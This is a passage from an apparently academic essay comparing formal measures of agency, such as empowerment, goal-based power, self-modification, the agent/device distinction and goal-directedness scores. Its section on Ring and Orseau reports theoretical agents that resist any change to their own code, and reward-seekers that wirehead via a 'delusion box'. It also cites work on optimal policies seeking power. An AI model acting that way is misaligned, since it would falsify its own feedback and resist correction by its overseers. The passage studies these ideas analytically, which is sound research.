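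Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and its empowerment are both above zero. Which systems qualify depends on whether this means potential or realized empowerment. If it means potential empowerment, a thermostat is an agent, because it reacts to the temperature and its switch can change the temperature. If it means realized empowerment, a reliable thermostat is not an agent, because anyone who knows the past temperatures can already predict what it will do, so its actions add no information. On this second reading, a thermostat with a loose contact that sometimes switches at random would be an agent. So would a chess program that picks its moves partly by chance, but not one that always plays the same move in the same position. Neither reading convincingly separates agents from other systems, and the condition is more plausible, in its potential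 form, as a minimum requirement than as a full definition.

More plasticity isn't always better either. In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) show how to find behaviour that maximizes plasticity in small simulated worlds. In one test, an agent chose between a room where its moves worked as intended and a room where every move sent it to a random cell. It went to the random room, where it kept getting new surprises to react to but couldn't control where it landed. In another test, with two states and two actions, the agent ended with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. That result is not clear evidence of a tension between plasticity and empowerment, because Lucas and Precup also prove that deterministic behaviour is enough to reach maximum plasticity, and deterministic behaviour always has zero realized empowerment.

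A system can have high plasticity without learning, as a thermostat in a draughty room can for years. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, points out that high plasticity may reflect quick reactions or resource-intensive learning, and proposes reporting it together with how much the agent's internal parameters change.

### The bulldozer problem

A person who climbs into a bulldozer can cause and see many more results than before, so their empowerment rises even though they are no more intelligent.

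One of Klyubin and colleagues' experiments has the same structure. A simulated robot could sense its rough direction from a signal source as one of 16 readings, and could jump up to four cells at a time. About 20 cells from the source, its empowerment over four jumps was at most 2.81 bits, equivalent to a free choice among seven of the readings. When the researchers allowed longer jumps, its empowerment rose to 4 bits, the maximum for 16 readings. The calculation included no program for choosing the jumps, so the increase can't have come from better choices.

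Empowerment is a maximum over everything the system could do, so it doesn't depend on which actions the system actually chooses. Salge and colleagues note that it assumes a controller free to choose any action, and Takahashi and Hayashi say that it is "not meant to score a particular controller implementation". Two chess programs facing the same position and opponent have the same empowerment, even if one plays at world-champion level and the other picks legal moves at random.

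Good choices can lower empowerment. A hiker who reaches a hut at the end of a narrow valley has fewer places to go next than one still at the crossroads, but the hut may be where the hiker wanted to be. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that a system that maximizes empowerment won't seek a goal if reaching it leaves the system with few options.

Empowerment may still be indirect evidence of intelligence, since bulldozers exist only because people were clever enough to design them. But the intelligence may be someone else's, because most drivers couldn't have designed a bulldozer. Whether the bulldozer counts as part of the driver depends on where the assessor draws the system's boundary.

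A possible fix is to keep the body fixed and take the maximum only over the ways of choosing actions that the system's memory and computing power allow. Abel and colleagues' definition permits this, and a system with a better memory could then score higher than another with the same body. But it is hard to decide which ways of choosing to include. If the assessor includes all of them, the system's own abilities don't affect the score. Including only the one that the system actually uses turns the score into realized empowerment, which is zero for a perfectly consistent chess champion.

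### Correcting for resources

Another possible correction, proposed by Takahashi and Hayashi, is to measure empowerment per joule of energy the system uses. Suppose the robot on the grid uses 1 joule per step, while a heavier one uses 10 joules but can travel up to two cells in a step. On open floor, the light robot can reach 5 cells in one step and the heavy one 13. The heavy robot has more empowerment (3.70 bits against 2.32) but less empowerment per joule (0.37 bits against 2.32).

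The ratio is sensitive to which energy use is counted. If standing still counted as using no energy, a light robot that moved once in a thousand steps would send about 13 bits per joule, because each of its rare moves would be very informative. The ratio would grow without limit as the moves became rarer. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore recommend counting all the energy the system uses, including while idle. They also suggest reporting the empowerment a system can achieve within a fixed energy budget, which avoids some of the problems with ratios. They describe the resulting numbers as relative to a particular benchmark, not universal.

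Measuring empowerment per joule removes the advantage of size, but it doesn't account for the driver. A well-maintained bulldozer scores higher than a rusty one, no matter who drives it.

### Power to reach goals

Several researchers have defined power in terms of goals instead of distinguishable results. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) uses a measure called POWER, which is roughly the average reward an ideal decision-maker could obtain from a given situation across many possible reward functions. Results that none of these functions reward do not increase it. Like empowerment, POWER describes a system's situation and not the quality of its choices, because it assumes ideal decisions.

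Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare empowerment with a goal-based measure by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham. It starts with a list of goals that a person might have. For each goal g, C(g) is the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, with an optional discount for delay. The person's power is

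Power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over the goals on the list. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable success. If ζ is 2, one certain goal gives log₂ 1 = 0, while two goals with a 50% chance each give log₂(0.25 + 0.25) = −1.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example in which the two measures rank the same options in opposite order. A robot assistant decides which of two sets of controls a person can use for three steps. The person has one of four goals, but the robot doesn't know which. One set of controls is a board of seven switches that have no effect on any of the goals. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, so there are 8³ = 512 possible courses of events, or 9 bits of empowerment. The other set lets the person reach one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or reach none, which gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 courses of events, or 3.70 bits. A robot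 that maximized the person's empowerment would therefore give them the useless switches. By the goal-based measure, the working controls score log₂ 4 = 2 and the switches score minus infinity, because they make every goal unreachable.

Empowerment and goal-based power disagree less in ordinary cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 situations each. Their results imply that the two measures put roughly four out of five pairs of situations in the same order. The measures still often disagreed, even though every outcome was a possible goal and so there were no useless switches to inflate empowerment.

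Another advantage of Heitzig and Potham's measure is that C(g) can depend on how the person actually behaves, so poor choices lower it. A bulldozer still raises the score, but we can now compare two drivers of the same bulldozer. Suppose there are four tasks, ζ is 2, and one driver completes each task with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5. The better driver scores log₂(4 × 0.81) = 1.70 and the worse driver scores log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0, although their potential empowerment is the same. This difference reflects how well they choose and carry out their actions, but it also depends on the list of tasks. If the assessor added three tasks that the worse driver always completes and the better driver never does, the worse driver would score 2, while the better driver would still score 1.70.

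## Measuring how much a system can change itself

Most of the measures so far treat a system as something fixed that acts on the world outside it, but systems also change themselves. Bodies heal, people learn, and some AI systems rewrite their own programs. Researchers have tried to classify such changes, to include them in a formula for intelligence, and to measure how far a system's survival depends on what it knows. None of these proposals gives a satisfactory measure of self-change, partly because it is hard to distinguish a change in a system's rules from a change in its state alone.

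### What a system can change

The mildest way for a system to act on itself is to hold a variable steady. A human body stays near 37 °C by sweating when it is hot and shivering when it is cold. This changes the body's activity without changing how it responds to heat and cold.

A system can also change its parameters, the adjustable numbers in its rules. In the 1940s, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that did this. It had four linked units, each with a needle whose movements affected the others. If a needle strayed beyond its limits, a switch moved that unit to another of 25 settings, and this continued until all the needles settled. *Mortal Computation* (2023) describes this as adaptation by trial and error. Together, the four switches had 25⁴ = 390,625 possible positions. Ashby chose the settings at random, so the homeostat searched blindly, and its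 search efficiency would be about zero even when it regained its balance.

A system can change itself more drastically by rewriting its own program. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) described a computer that could rewrite any part of its own code once it had proved that the rewrite was useful. The machine starts with axioms about its hardware, software and environment, and with a utility function, which scores outcomes by how good they are. A proof searcher then looks for a program that rewrites the machine and a proof that running it would increase utility. The proof must also show that making the change now is better than continuing to search. *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007) notes that a rewrite may even destroy the proof searcher.

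In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the computer scientist Laurent Orseau objects that searching for the required proofs would take far too long, and that the design is not precise enough to show whether it works. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a deeper difficulty. If the machine's logic lets it trust its own future reasoning too freely, the logic may become inconsistent and lead the machine to approve obviously bad changes, but if the logic is too weak, the machine may be unable to approve obviously good ones.

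*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing. The system starts with one coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent uses records of its own test performance to propose an improvement, then edits its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code. The system can pick any agent in the archive, but it favours those with high scores and few offspring.

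After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were practical, such as replacing a few lines instead of a whole file, or making several attempts and using a model to choose the best.

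Self-modification accounts for only part of this gain. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes, even after better agents had emerged, and the best score on SWE-bench still rose to 39.0%. By that comparison, 11 of the 30 percentage points depended on agents improving themselves. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for Polyglot, so this split is rough.

None of these machines adopts a new goal for its own sake. A Gödel machine evaluates every rewrite by its current utility function, so it would replace that function only if doing so served its current goal. The Darwin Gödel Machine's goal is always a higher test score. People do change their goals, like the student who gave up the piano for gardening.

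| What changes | Example | What stays fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activity that keeps a variable steady | Sweating in hot weather | The target temperature and the body's way of responding |
| Parameters | The homeostat | The available settings and the limits that trigger a switch |
| Program | The Darwin Gödel Machine | The language model, the selection procedure and the test |
| Goals | The student who took up gardening | Perhaps some deeper values |

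Engineers can move items out of the last column. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit their own procedure for making changes. But something must still determine how each change happens, even if it is only the hardware.

### Reactive, stateful and adaptive systems

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) sort systems into three classes based on whether the way they respond changes. They look at how a system turns inputs into outputs because they distrust behaviour as evidence of agency, since very different mechanisms can behave alike.

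A reactive system has no memory. Its output R at time t is

R(t) = α(t) × I(t) + ε(t)

where I is the input, ε is random error and α is a gain, the number that multiplies the input. The gain may drift over time but never depends on the input. Anyone who knows the gain can work out the input from the output, apart from the error. A simple electrical resistor is an example.

A stateful system can remember earlier inputs and change the input in ways that nobody can reverse, but it always does so by the same rule, T:

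R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t)

In an adaptive system the rule changes too, and a second rule, G, updates it after each output:

Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ

Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

Suppose an amplifier halves its gain whenever its output exceeds 8. It starts with a gain of 1, so an input of 10 produces an output of 10. The gain then falls to 0.5, and the next input of 10 produces an output of 5. The amplifier responds differently to the same input because of its own earlier output.

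Kagan and colleagues simulated one device of each class. The reactive device was a "thermostatic switch" that alternates between two gains. The stateful device was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it received earlier. The adaptive device was the memristor with two slow adjustments added, one to the strength of its input and one to the baseline. These adjustments keep the average and variability of its internal state close to set targets.

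With a regularly repeating input, the switch responded instantly and identically each time. The ordinary memristor lagged slightly behind its input. A plot of its current against its voltage formed a loop, which shows memory because the same voltage produced different currents depending on what came before. This loop stayed the same in every cycle. The adaptive memristor's lag grew, and its loop gradually shifted.

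Kagan and colleagues conclude that the adaptive class is necessary for agency but not sufficient. They also hold that belonging to this class does not give a system moral status, which they think requires consciousness.

The thermostat is a poor example of the reactive class. A real one can't be purely reactive in Kagan and colleagues' sense, because you can't tell from "heater on" whether the room is at 10 °C or 15 °C. Many thermostats also have a memory. If the heater comes on below 19 °C and goes off above 21 °C, then at 20 °C it may be on or off, depending on whether the room has been warming or cooling. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats as reactive but "bang-bang" thermostats, which are the same thing, as stateful. Their simulated switch avoids the problem only because it ignores the temperature and changes its gain at regular intervals.

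One of their tests for adaptation is also unreliable. They gave each device an input that sped up from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second and estimated the device's gain over successive four-second stretches. The ordinary memristor's gain settled at a constant value, while the adaptive memristor's gain rose. But the gain of a simple electronic filter that passes slow signals and blocks fast ones would also change in this test. With a cutoff of 1 cycle per second, its estimated gain would fall from about 1 to about 0.01, although Kagan and colleagues class such filters as stateful. The shifting loop is better evidence because the input in that test repeated at a constant rate.

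### When a change of rule is a change of state

The amplifier can also be described as a system whose state is a number, g, which starts at 1. Its rule is to multiply the input by g, then halve g if the result exceeds 8. This rule never changes, so under this description the amplifier is a stateful system.

The same move works for every adaptive system. If we count the changing rule T as part of the state, then T and the input together determine the output and the next T:

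(Rₜ, Tₜ₊₁) = F(Tₜ, Iₜ, εₜ)

The function F combines the system's way of responding with its way of updating, G, and F stays the same throughout. Kagan and colleagues come close to this description when they call the changing transformation "a state variable".

We can also turn a stateful system into an adaptive one. In their model of the ordinary memristor, the output is the current i, which equals the voltage divided by the resistance. The resistance depends on an internal state η, which changes according to

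dη/dt = k × i − a × η

where k and a are constants. The output current therefore changes the internal state, which changes the resistance, which changes how the memristor responds to the next voltage. That is just what the equations for an adaptive system require. In the adaptive memristor, by contrast, the slow adjustments depend directly on averages of the internal state and only indirectly on the output. On a strict reading of the equations, the ordinary memristor fits the definition of an adaptive system better than the adaptive memristor does.

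Kagan and colleagues reply that the ordinary memristor's law keeps the same form and constants. But so does the law of the adaptive memristor, whose targets and rates of adjustment never change. A similar ambiguity appears in *Memristors for the Curious Outsiders* (2018), where a circuit described by three fixed equations "adapts" by settling into a new steady state after its input changes. Kagan and colleagues also class recurrent neural networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves, as adaptive. After training, the connection strengths in these networks usually stay fixed and only the activity changes, much like the state of an ordinary memristor.

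The best way to preserve the distinction is probably to compare how fast variables change. A variable that hardly changes while a system responds to an input acts like a rule for that response. The adaptive memristor's internal state changes within each input cycle, whereas its adjustments build up over many cycles. This is a real physical difference, but it comes in degrees, since one variable can change twice as slowly as another or a thousand times as slowly. Adaptivity would then be a quantity, and someone would have to decide how much of it agency requires.

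Without a rule for choosing how to describe a system, the proposed condition for agency excludes very little, because almost anything with a memory can count as adaptive. The case for the condition is also weak, because Kagan and colleagues rely largely on the intuition that a thermostat merely reacts. An ordinary chess program never changes its rules, yet it is an agent in the broad sense because it steers outcomes toward a goal, winning the game. They could deny that this is genuine agency, but they would need a reason that doesn't already assume that genuine agents change their own rules.

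### Agents that their environment can change

Universal intelligence scores a policy that stays fixed from the first cycle. Orseau and his colleague Mark Ring removed this restriction in stages. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) considers variants of AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest universal intelligence, in which the agent's code is part of the environment. At each step, the agent produces an action and a proposed next program for itself. The environment returns an observation and the program the agent will run next, which may not be the one it proposed. Such an agent can die, in the sense that its new program no longer pursues its goal.

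One of these agents has survival as its only goal. It receives a utility of 1 whenever its program is identical to the original and 0 otherwise, so it tries to prevent any change to itself. This can stop it from learning. Suppose one of its actions might cause the environment to delete its program for a single step and then restore it. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it will never try that action again, so it will never find out whether the danger has passed.

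Ring and Orseau also gave their agents a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its own observations. An agent that seeks rewards will use the box to give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If p is the probability it assigns to having such a box, and r is the average reward it expects without using it, it will start using the box by the time that

p > 1 ÷ (2 − r)

If r is 0.5, for example, this happens by the time the agent is about 67% sure. Of the four kinds of agent compared, only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids using the box constantly, because it can't learn anything new from observations it wrote itself.

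An agent that can give itself the maximum reward forever can only lose reward by losing that ability. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent therefore behaves exactly like the best survival agent. Such an agent could be extremely capable and still put its effort into staying the same.

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, went further and let the environment run the agent's program as well as store it. The agent then has only as much memory and computing time as the environment provides. Its expected success is

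V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ × u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

Here πₜ is the entire contents of the agent's memory at step t, including its program, and the sum runs over all possible values of πₜ. ρ is the probability that the environment produces those contents, given the earlier ones. u is the utility of the history so far, and γₜ is the weight of step t. The most intelligent agent is the initial program with the highest V among those up to some maximum length.

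This score handles self-change sensibly. A rewrite that helps the agent reach its goal raises V, a harmful one lowers it, and one that does neither leaves it unchanged. But the formula doesn't distinguish self-change from change by others, so an improvement adds the same amount whether the agent wrote it or a programmer installed it. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that the boundary between agent and environment "may quickly blur or disappear" after the first step. They imagine an agent in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent's goal is to preserve a pattern of cells, its "heart", which may drift away from the cells where the agent began. Orseau says in the MIRI interview that the framework even covers stones, as programs that ignore their inputs and always produce the same output.

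An environment that contains an agent's code can also single out that agent for low rewards. Orseau and Ring point out that, for any agent, some environment always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent 1. No agent can therefore match all the others in every environment, and the ranking depends on ρ, much as universal intelligence depends on the choice of reference machine. If ρ describes the real universe, nobody knows enough about it to calculate the score.

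### The information a system needs to survive

Measures of improvement don't count healing, because it only restores a system. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) come closer to capturing self-maintenance. They measure how much a system's continued existence depends on the information it has about its surroundings.

They scramble that information and see whether the system lasts as well without it. If we swapped rocks between fields, they would be about as intact after a year as if we had left them alone. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean would still be a hurricane an hour later. But birds that hide food and remember where it is would be more likely to die if we moved them to a different forest. A rock may outlast a bird, but its survival doesn't depend on information about its surroundings.

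To turn this into a number, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use entropy, the measure of variety or uncertainty that also appears in the definition of empowerment. Only a tiny share of the ways to arrange a bird's atoms make a living bird. If we are very uncertain how the atoms will be arranged, the bird is therefore probably dead. The value of the information is the entropy that scrambling adds:

Value = S(scrambled) − S(actual)

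where S is the entropy of the system's state after a chosen time. The value can be negative. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would do better without the information.

They also count how many bits help a system survive. Suppose food is equally likely to be in either of two places, and an animal knows which one. It also knows 1,000 bits of useless facts about its surroundings. Only 1 of its 1,001 bits helps it survive.

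In a simulation, food is equally likely to appear in any of five places in a row, and an agent in the middle knows where it is. The agent therefore has log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information about the food. But it can eat anything within one place of itself, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the far left, in one of the three middle places or at the far right. These possibilities have probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 1.37 bits, so about 59% of the agent's information is useful for survival.

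Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a physical system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of such information, which makes agency a matter of degree. They leave open which of their quantities best measures agency. The researcher also has to choose the system's boundary, the length of time and the measure of survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit that low entropy is an imperfect measure of survival because it doesn't guarantee that the system remains the same thing. A human who somehow turned into a rhinoceros would count as having survived, because both have low entropy.

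The amount of information a system needs also depends on how hard it is for the system to survive. A dog that eats from the same bowl every day needs less information to survive than a stray that has to find its food, but it isn't less intelligent. The basic measure also doesn't count information inside the body, such as the signals a cell uses to locate a tear in its membrane. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a variant could measure information passing between a system's own parts, which would make it better suited to studying healing.

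### When self-change does harm

Empowerment is the largest amount of information a system's actions can carry into its later observations. We could also apply this measure to changes inside the system. Suppose a device can switch itself to any of eight internal settings and can later detect which one it is in. Its empowerment over its settings is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If it couldn't change its setting, its empowerment would be log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

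This number is a poor measure of intelligence. A device with a million settings that all work equally well would have about 20 bits, though it would gain nothing by switching between them. Adding a ninth setting that permanently locks the device with eight settings would raise its empowerment to 3.17 bits, but using that setting would reduce its empowerment to 0.

Self-changes often went wrong in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run. Only 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code at a basic level, and the system discarded the rest. If every change carried that risk and nothing screened the results, an agent would have about a 1 in 800 chance of still being able to edit code after ten changes.

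Even with usable changes, the result depended on which versions the system kept and built on. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the latest working version, the best SWE-bench score was 23.0%, barely above the original 20.0%. Building only on the best agent so far raised the score to 39.7%, compared with 50.0% for the full method. The final agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their own parents, so a strict rule against temporary losses would have eliminated the lineage that produced it. The agents could not change the procedure that decided which versions to keep, and that procedure contributed as much to the result as their ability to rewrite themselves.

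A more useful measure would therefore be how much a system's changes improve it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a score for each clade, meaning an agent and all its descendants. Suppose that one agent solves 40% of programming tasks and its descendants average 42%, while another solves 30% and its descendants average 55%. The second agent is the better starting point for improvement, even though the first is currently the better programmer. A clade score separates present skill from the capacity for useful self-change, at least when the tasks resemble self-modification, as programming tasks do for a program that edits its own code.

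How often a system changes itself doesn't measure how useful those changes are. A Gödel machine that found no provable improvement would leave itself unchanged, but it might already be very good at reaching its goal. A score for improvement also needs a standard that stays the same before and after the change, so it can't measure whether a change of goals, like the student's switch from piano to gardening, is an improvement.

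## Who decides what the goal is and where the system ends?

To score a system's success at a goal, someone has to decide what the goal is, and every measure so far also requires someone to draw a boundary around the system. Both decisions are easy for a chess program, because its programmers gave it the goal of winning and people agree on what belongs to the program. It is harder to decide the goal of an amoeba, which can't tell anyone what it is trying to do, or the boundary of a person who needs a phone to find the way home. If assessors may choose goals and boundaries as they like, a score could depend more on their choices than on the system.

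### Goals as a way of predicting

One answer is that a system has a goal when ascribing the goal to it helps someone predict what it will do. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of nature to the computer's physical state, which is possible in principle but far too laborious. From the design stance, we follow the program's instructions and assume that every part works as intended. From the intentional stance, we assume that the computer wants to win and knows the position, and we look for the most rational move. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the other two stances.

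Dennett concluded that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to somebody's strategy, or stance, for explaining and predicting it. People choose a stance for practical reasons and can switch between stances, treating a computer as rational while playing a game against it and as a physical object while repairing it. Dennett did not claim that the computer really has beliefs and desires. He thought that calling these states something else would leave the predictions unchanged.

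John McCarthy applied the same idea to a much simpler machine in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He ascribed three possible beliefs to a thermostat (that the room is too cold, too hot or all right) and one goal, that the room should be all right. He accepted that people can understand thermostats without doing so, but thought such a simple case makes it clearer what ascribing a belief involves.

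McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which leaves open what it takes to have a goal. In a 2016 essay, the computer scientist Rich Sutton used Dennett's idea to fill this gap. He proposed that a goal-seeking system is one that is more usefully understood in terms of its outcomes than its mechanisms. For the people who live in a house, it is more useful to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the house warm, while a technician is better off thinking about its wiring.

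Taken literally, this means the thermostat loses its goal, and with it any intelligence, when the technician opens the cover. But the resident and the technician agree on everything the thermostat will do. They differ only in which description they find more convenient. A measure of intelligence needs a standard of usefulness that doesn't depend on the observer.

### Goals that fit anything

Without such a standard, anyone can find a goal for anything. A rock on a slope might have the goal of reaching the bottom. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) adds that the rock might have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock, which it always achieves. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 °C might have the goal of doing so.

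Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, face a mathematical version of this problem. They describe a goal as a reward function, which gives a number to each outcome. If a mouse gets a reward of 0 whatever it does, then running left, running right and sitting still are all optimal, because each earns the highest possible reward. A constant reward therefore fits any behaviour. Any behaviour also fits a reward tailored to it, which is 1 for exactly what the mouse did and 0 for anything else, much like the supposed wish for one particular sequence of 30 coin flips.

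Neither goal meets Yudkowsky's condition of making future events easier to predict. The constant reward is the same for every action, and nobody could have written down the made-to-measure reward until the mouse had finished.

### Four choices in a reference frame

Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame, meaning a set of prior choices. They start from an account by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that each condition depends on a choice.

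They illustrate the boundary problem with Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick may be part of how they act and observe, or just another object. Software has the same ambiguity. When a learning program processes its observations with a neural network, the boundary could enclose the whole network, or only its last few layers, so that the earlier layers belong to the environment. The computer scientist Nan Jiang has shown that this choice can change important quantities, including which policy is best.

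A wall knocked over by a wrecking ball illustrates the problem of identifying an action's source. We could describe falling as something the wall does, but the energy came from the ball and its operator. Zachary Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the results of their method for finding agents in a causal model depend on which variables the model contains. If a model includes the ball and the wall but omits the operator, the collapse seems to start with the ball.

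Choosing a system's goal requires some further principle to explain, for example, why "set the temperature to 20 °C" isn't a meaningful goal for a broken thermostat. Whether a system is adaptive also depends on what counts as adapting. Abel and colleagues imagine a policy that always gives the same action for the same input. It is adaptive if adapting only means that the output changes in response to the input, but not if the policy itself has to change.

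These examples are good evidence that somebody has to choose, but they don't establish that the choices are arbitrary, as Abel and colleagues also claim. Abel and colleagues claim only that some systems have two plausible frames with opposite verdicts about the source of action or adaptivity. Other systems may get the same verdict in every plausible frame. An adult human is an agent on any boundary that includes the whole body and any standard of adaptation that people have seriously proposed, whereas a rock counts as an agent only if we make lenient choices about its goal, the source of its motion and its adaptivity all at once.

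### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's stances into a calculation. An observer can describe a system as a device, which follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which chooses actions that serve a goal but sometimes makes mistakes. If both descriptions start with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent ÷ (M_agent + M_device)

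Here M_agent is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the goals the observer considers, and M_device is its probability averaged over all the rules. A falling stone is a device, because physics predicts its curved path and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the curve. The neural network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is better described as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of the network's weights. A thermostat is borderline, because both descriptions are about equally simple.

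Orseau and his co-authors tested the method on a simulated object moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which allows about 280 trillion rules. An agent's goal was to reach one of the balloons. The published probabilities imply the following odds.

| Path | Better description | Approximate odds |
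| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon that is 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another; agents can't change goals | Device | 1 trillion to 1 |
| The same path; agents can change goals | Agent | 700 trillion to 1 |

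The odds measure the strength of the evidence, not the amount of agency. The clumsy route to a balloon gets higher odds than the direct one because a longer path provides more evidence. The random path counts as a device only because the method allows just two descriptions, agent and device, and neither predicts the path well.

In the last two rows, the path is the same, but the verdict reverses when the observer makes a different choice. An observer who tries all three descriptions still has a good reason to describe the system as an agent that can change goals, because that description predicts the path far better than describing it as a fixed-goal agent or a device.

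The list of devices also matters. If it includes every possible computer program, it includes programs that work out what an agent would do and then do it. If rewriting an agent as such a program adds 20 bits to its description, the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed about a million to one, however long the observer watches. The number of added bits depends on the programming language, as universal intelligence does.

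### Changing what actions do

As Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) explain Kenton and colleagues' test in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, an agent would change its policy if it knew that its decisions affected the world differently. Watching a system in its usual surroundings is therefore not enough to apply the test. Suppose an electrician connects a thermostat's "on" signal to an air conditioner instead of a heater. The thermostat will keep sending the signal in a cold room and make the room colder, while a person at the same switch would soon stop. For this reason, Miehling and colleagues don't count thermostats as agents.

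It is less clear what "knowing" means for other machines. If two players agree that bishops will move like knights, an ordinary chess program will keep playing by the old rules. If someone also edits the rules that the program searches with, it will find good moves in the new game. Whether a machine passes the test also depends on where the system ends. An engineer who knew about the air conditioner would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its engineer together could pass.

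The test also gives only a yes-or-no answer, and researchers have to label by hand which variables describe mechanisms and which describe events. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) mention both limitations in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* and propose a graded measure.

### A score for goal-directedness

Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better a goal predicts a system's behaviour than random guessing does. In their example, a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves toward it 80% of the time. The proposed goal gives a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

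A mouse that wants cheese may be good or bad at getting it. For every possible level of success, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that achieves that level, which avoids assuming anything else about the mouse. They then use whichever of these policies predicts the real mouse best:

MEG = max E[Σ (ln q(D | O) − ln(1/n))]

Here q is one of the policies, D is a decision, O is what the system observes before deciding, and n is the number of options. The sum runs over all the decisions, and E is the average over what the system really does. The best policy for predicting this mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, so

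MEG = 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because this is just as unlikely to happen by accident.

Under MEG, a constant reward predicts random behaviour, so every system scores 0 for it. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) instead examines whether a system's internal workings are consistent with having beliefs and acting optimally on them. With a constant reward, though, any behaviour would count as optimal.

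Goals tailored to a system's behavior are a bigger problem for MEG. If a goal can refer to a system's own actions, every system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see no point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes. They recommend goals about the effects of actions, such as where the mouse ends up.

This still doesn't exclude the rock. Suppose a slope can face in any of four directions and the assessor treats the direction the rock rolls as its decision. The rock always rolls downhill, so for the goal of reaching lower ground it scores ln 4 ≈ 1.39, twice as much as the perfect mouse. If the assessor instead says that gravity leaves the rock only one option, the rock scores ln 1 = 0. The score depends on which options the assessor counts, as it did with search efficiency.

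One of MacDermott and colleagues' experiments shows how hard it is to identify a goal even when there clearly is one. They simulated agents that took the best route across a grid to a target while avoiding a cliff. As they enlarged the target from one square to four, the score for the goal of reaching it fell, because a larger target is easier to reach by accident. But when they searched for the goal that best fitted the agents' behaviour, the score stayed high. The agents always headed for the nearest part of the target, so they behaved as if only those squares were the goal.

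### The case against an objective measure

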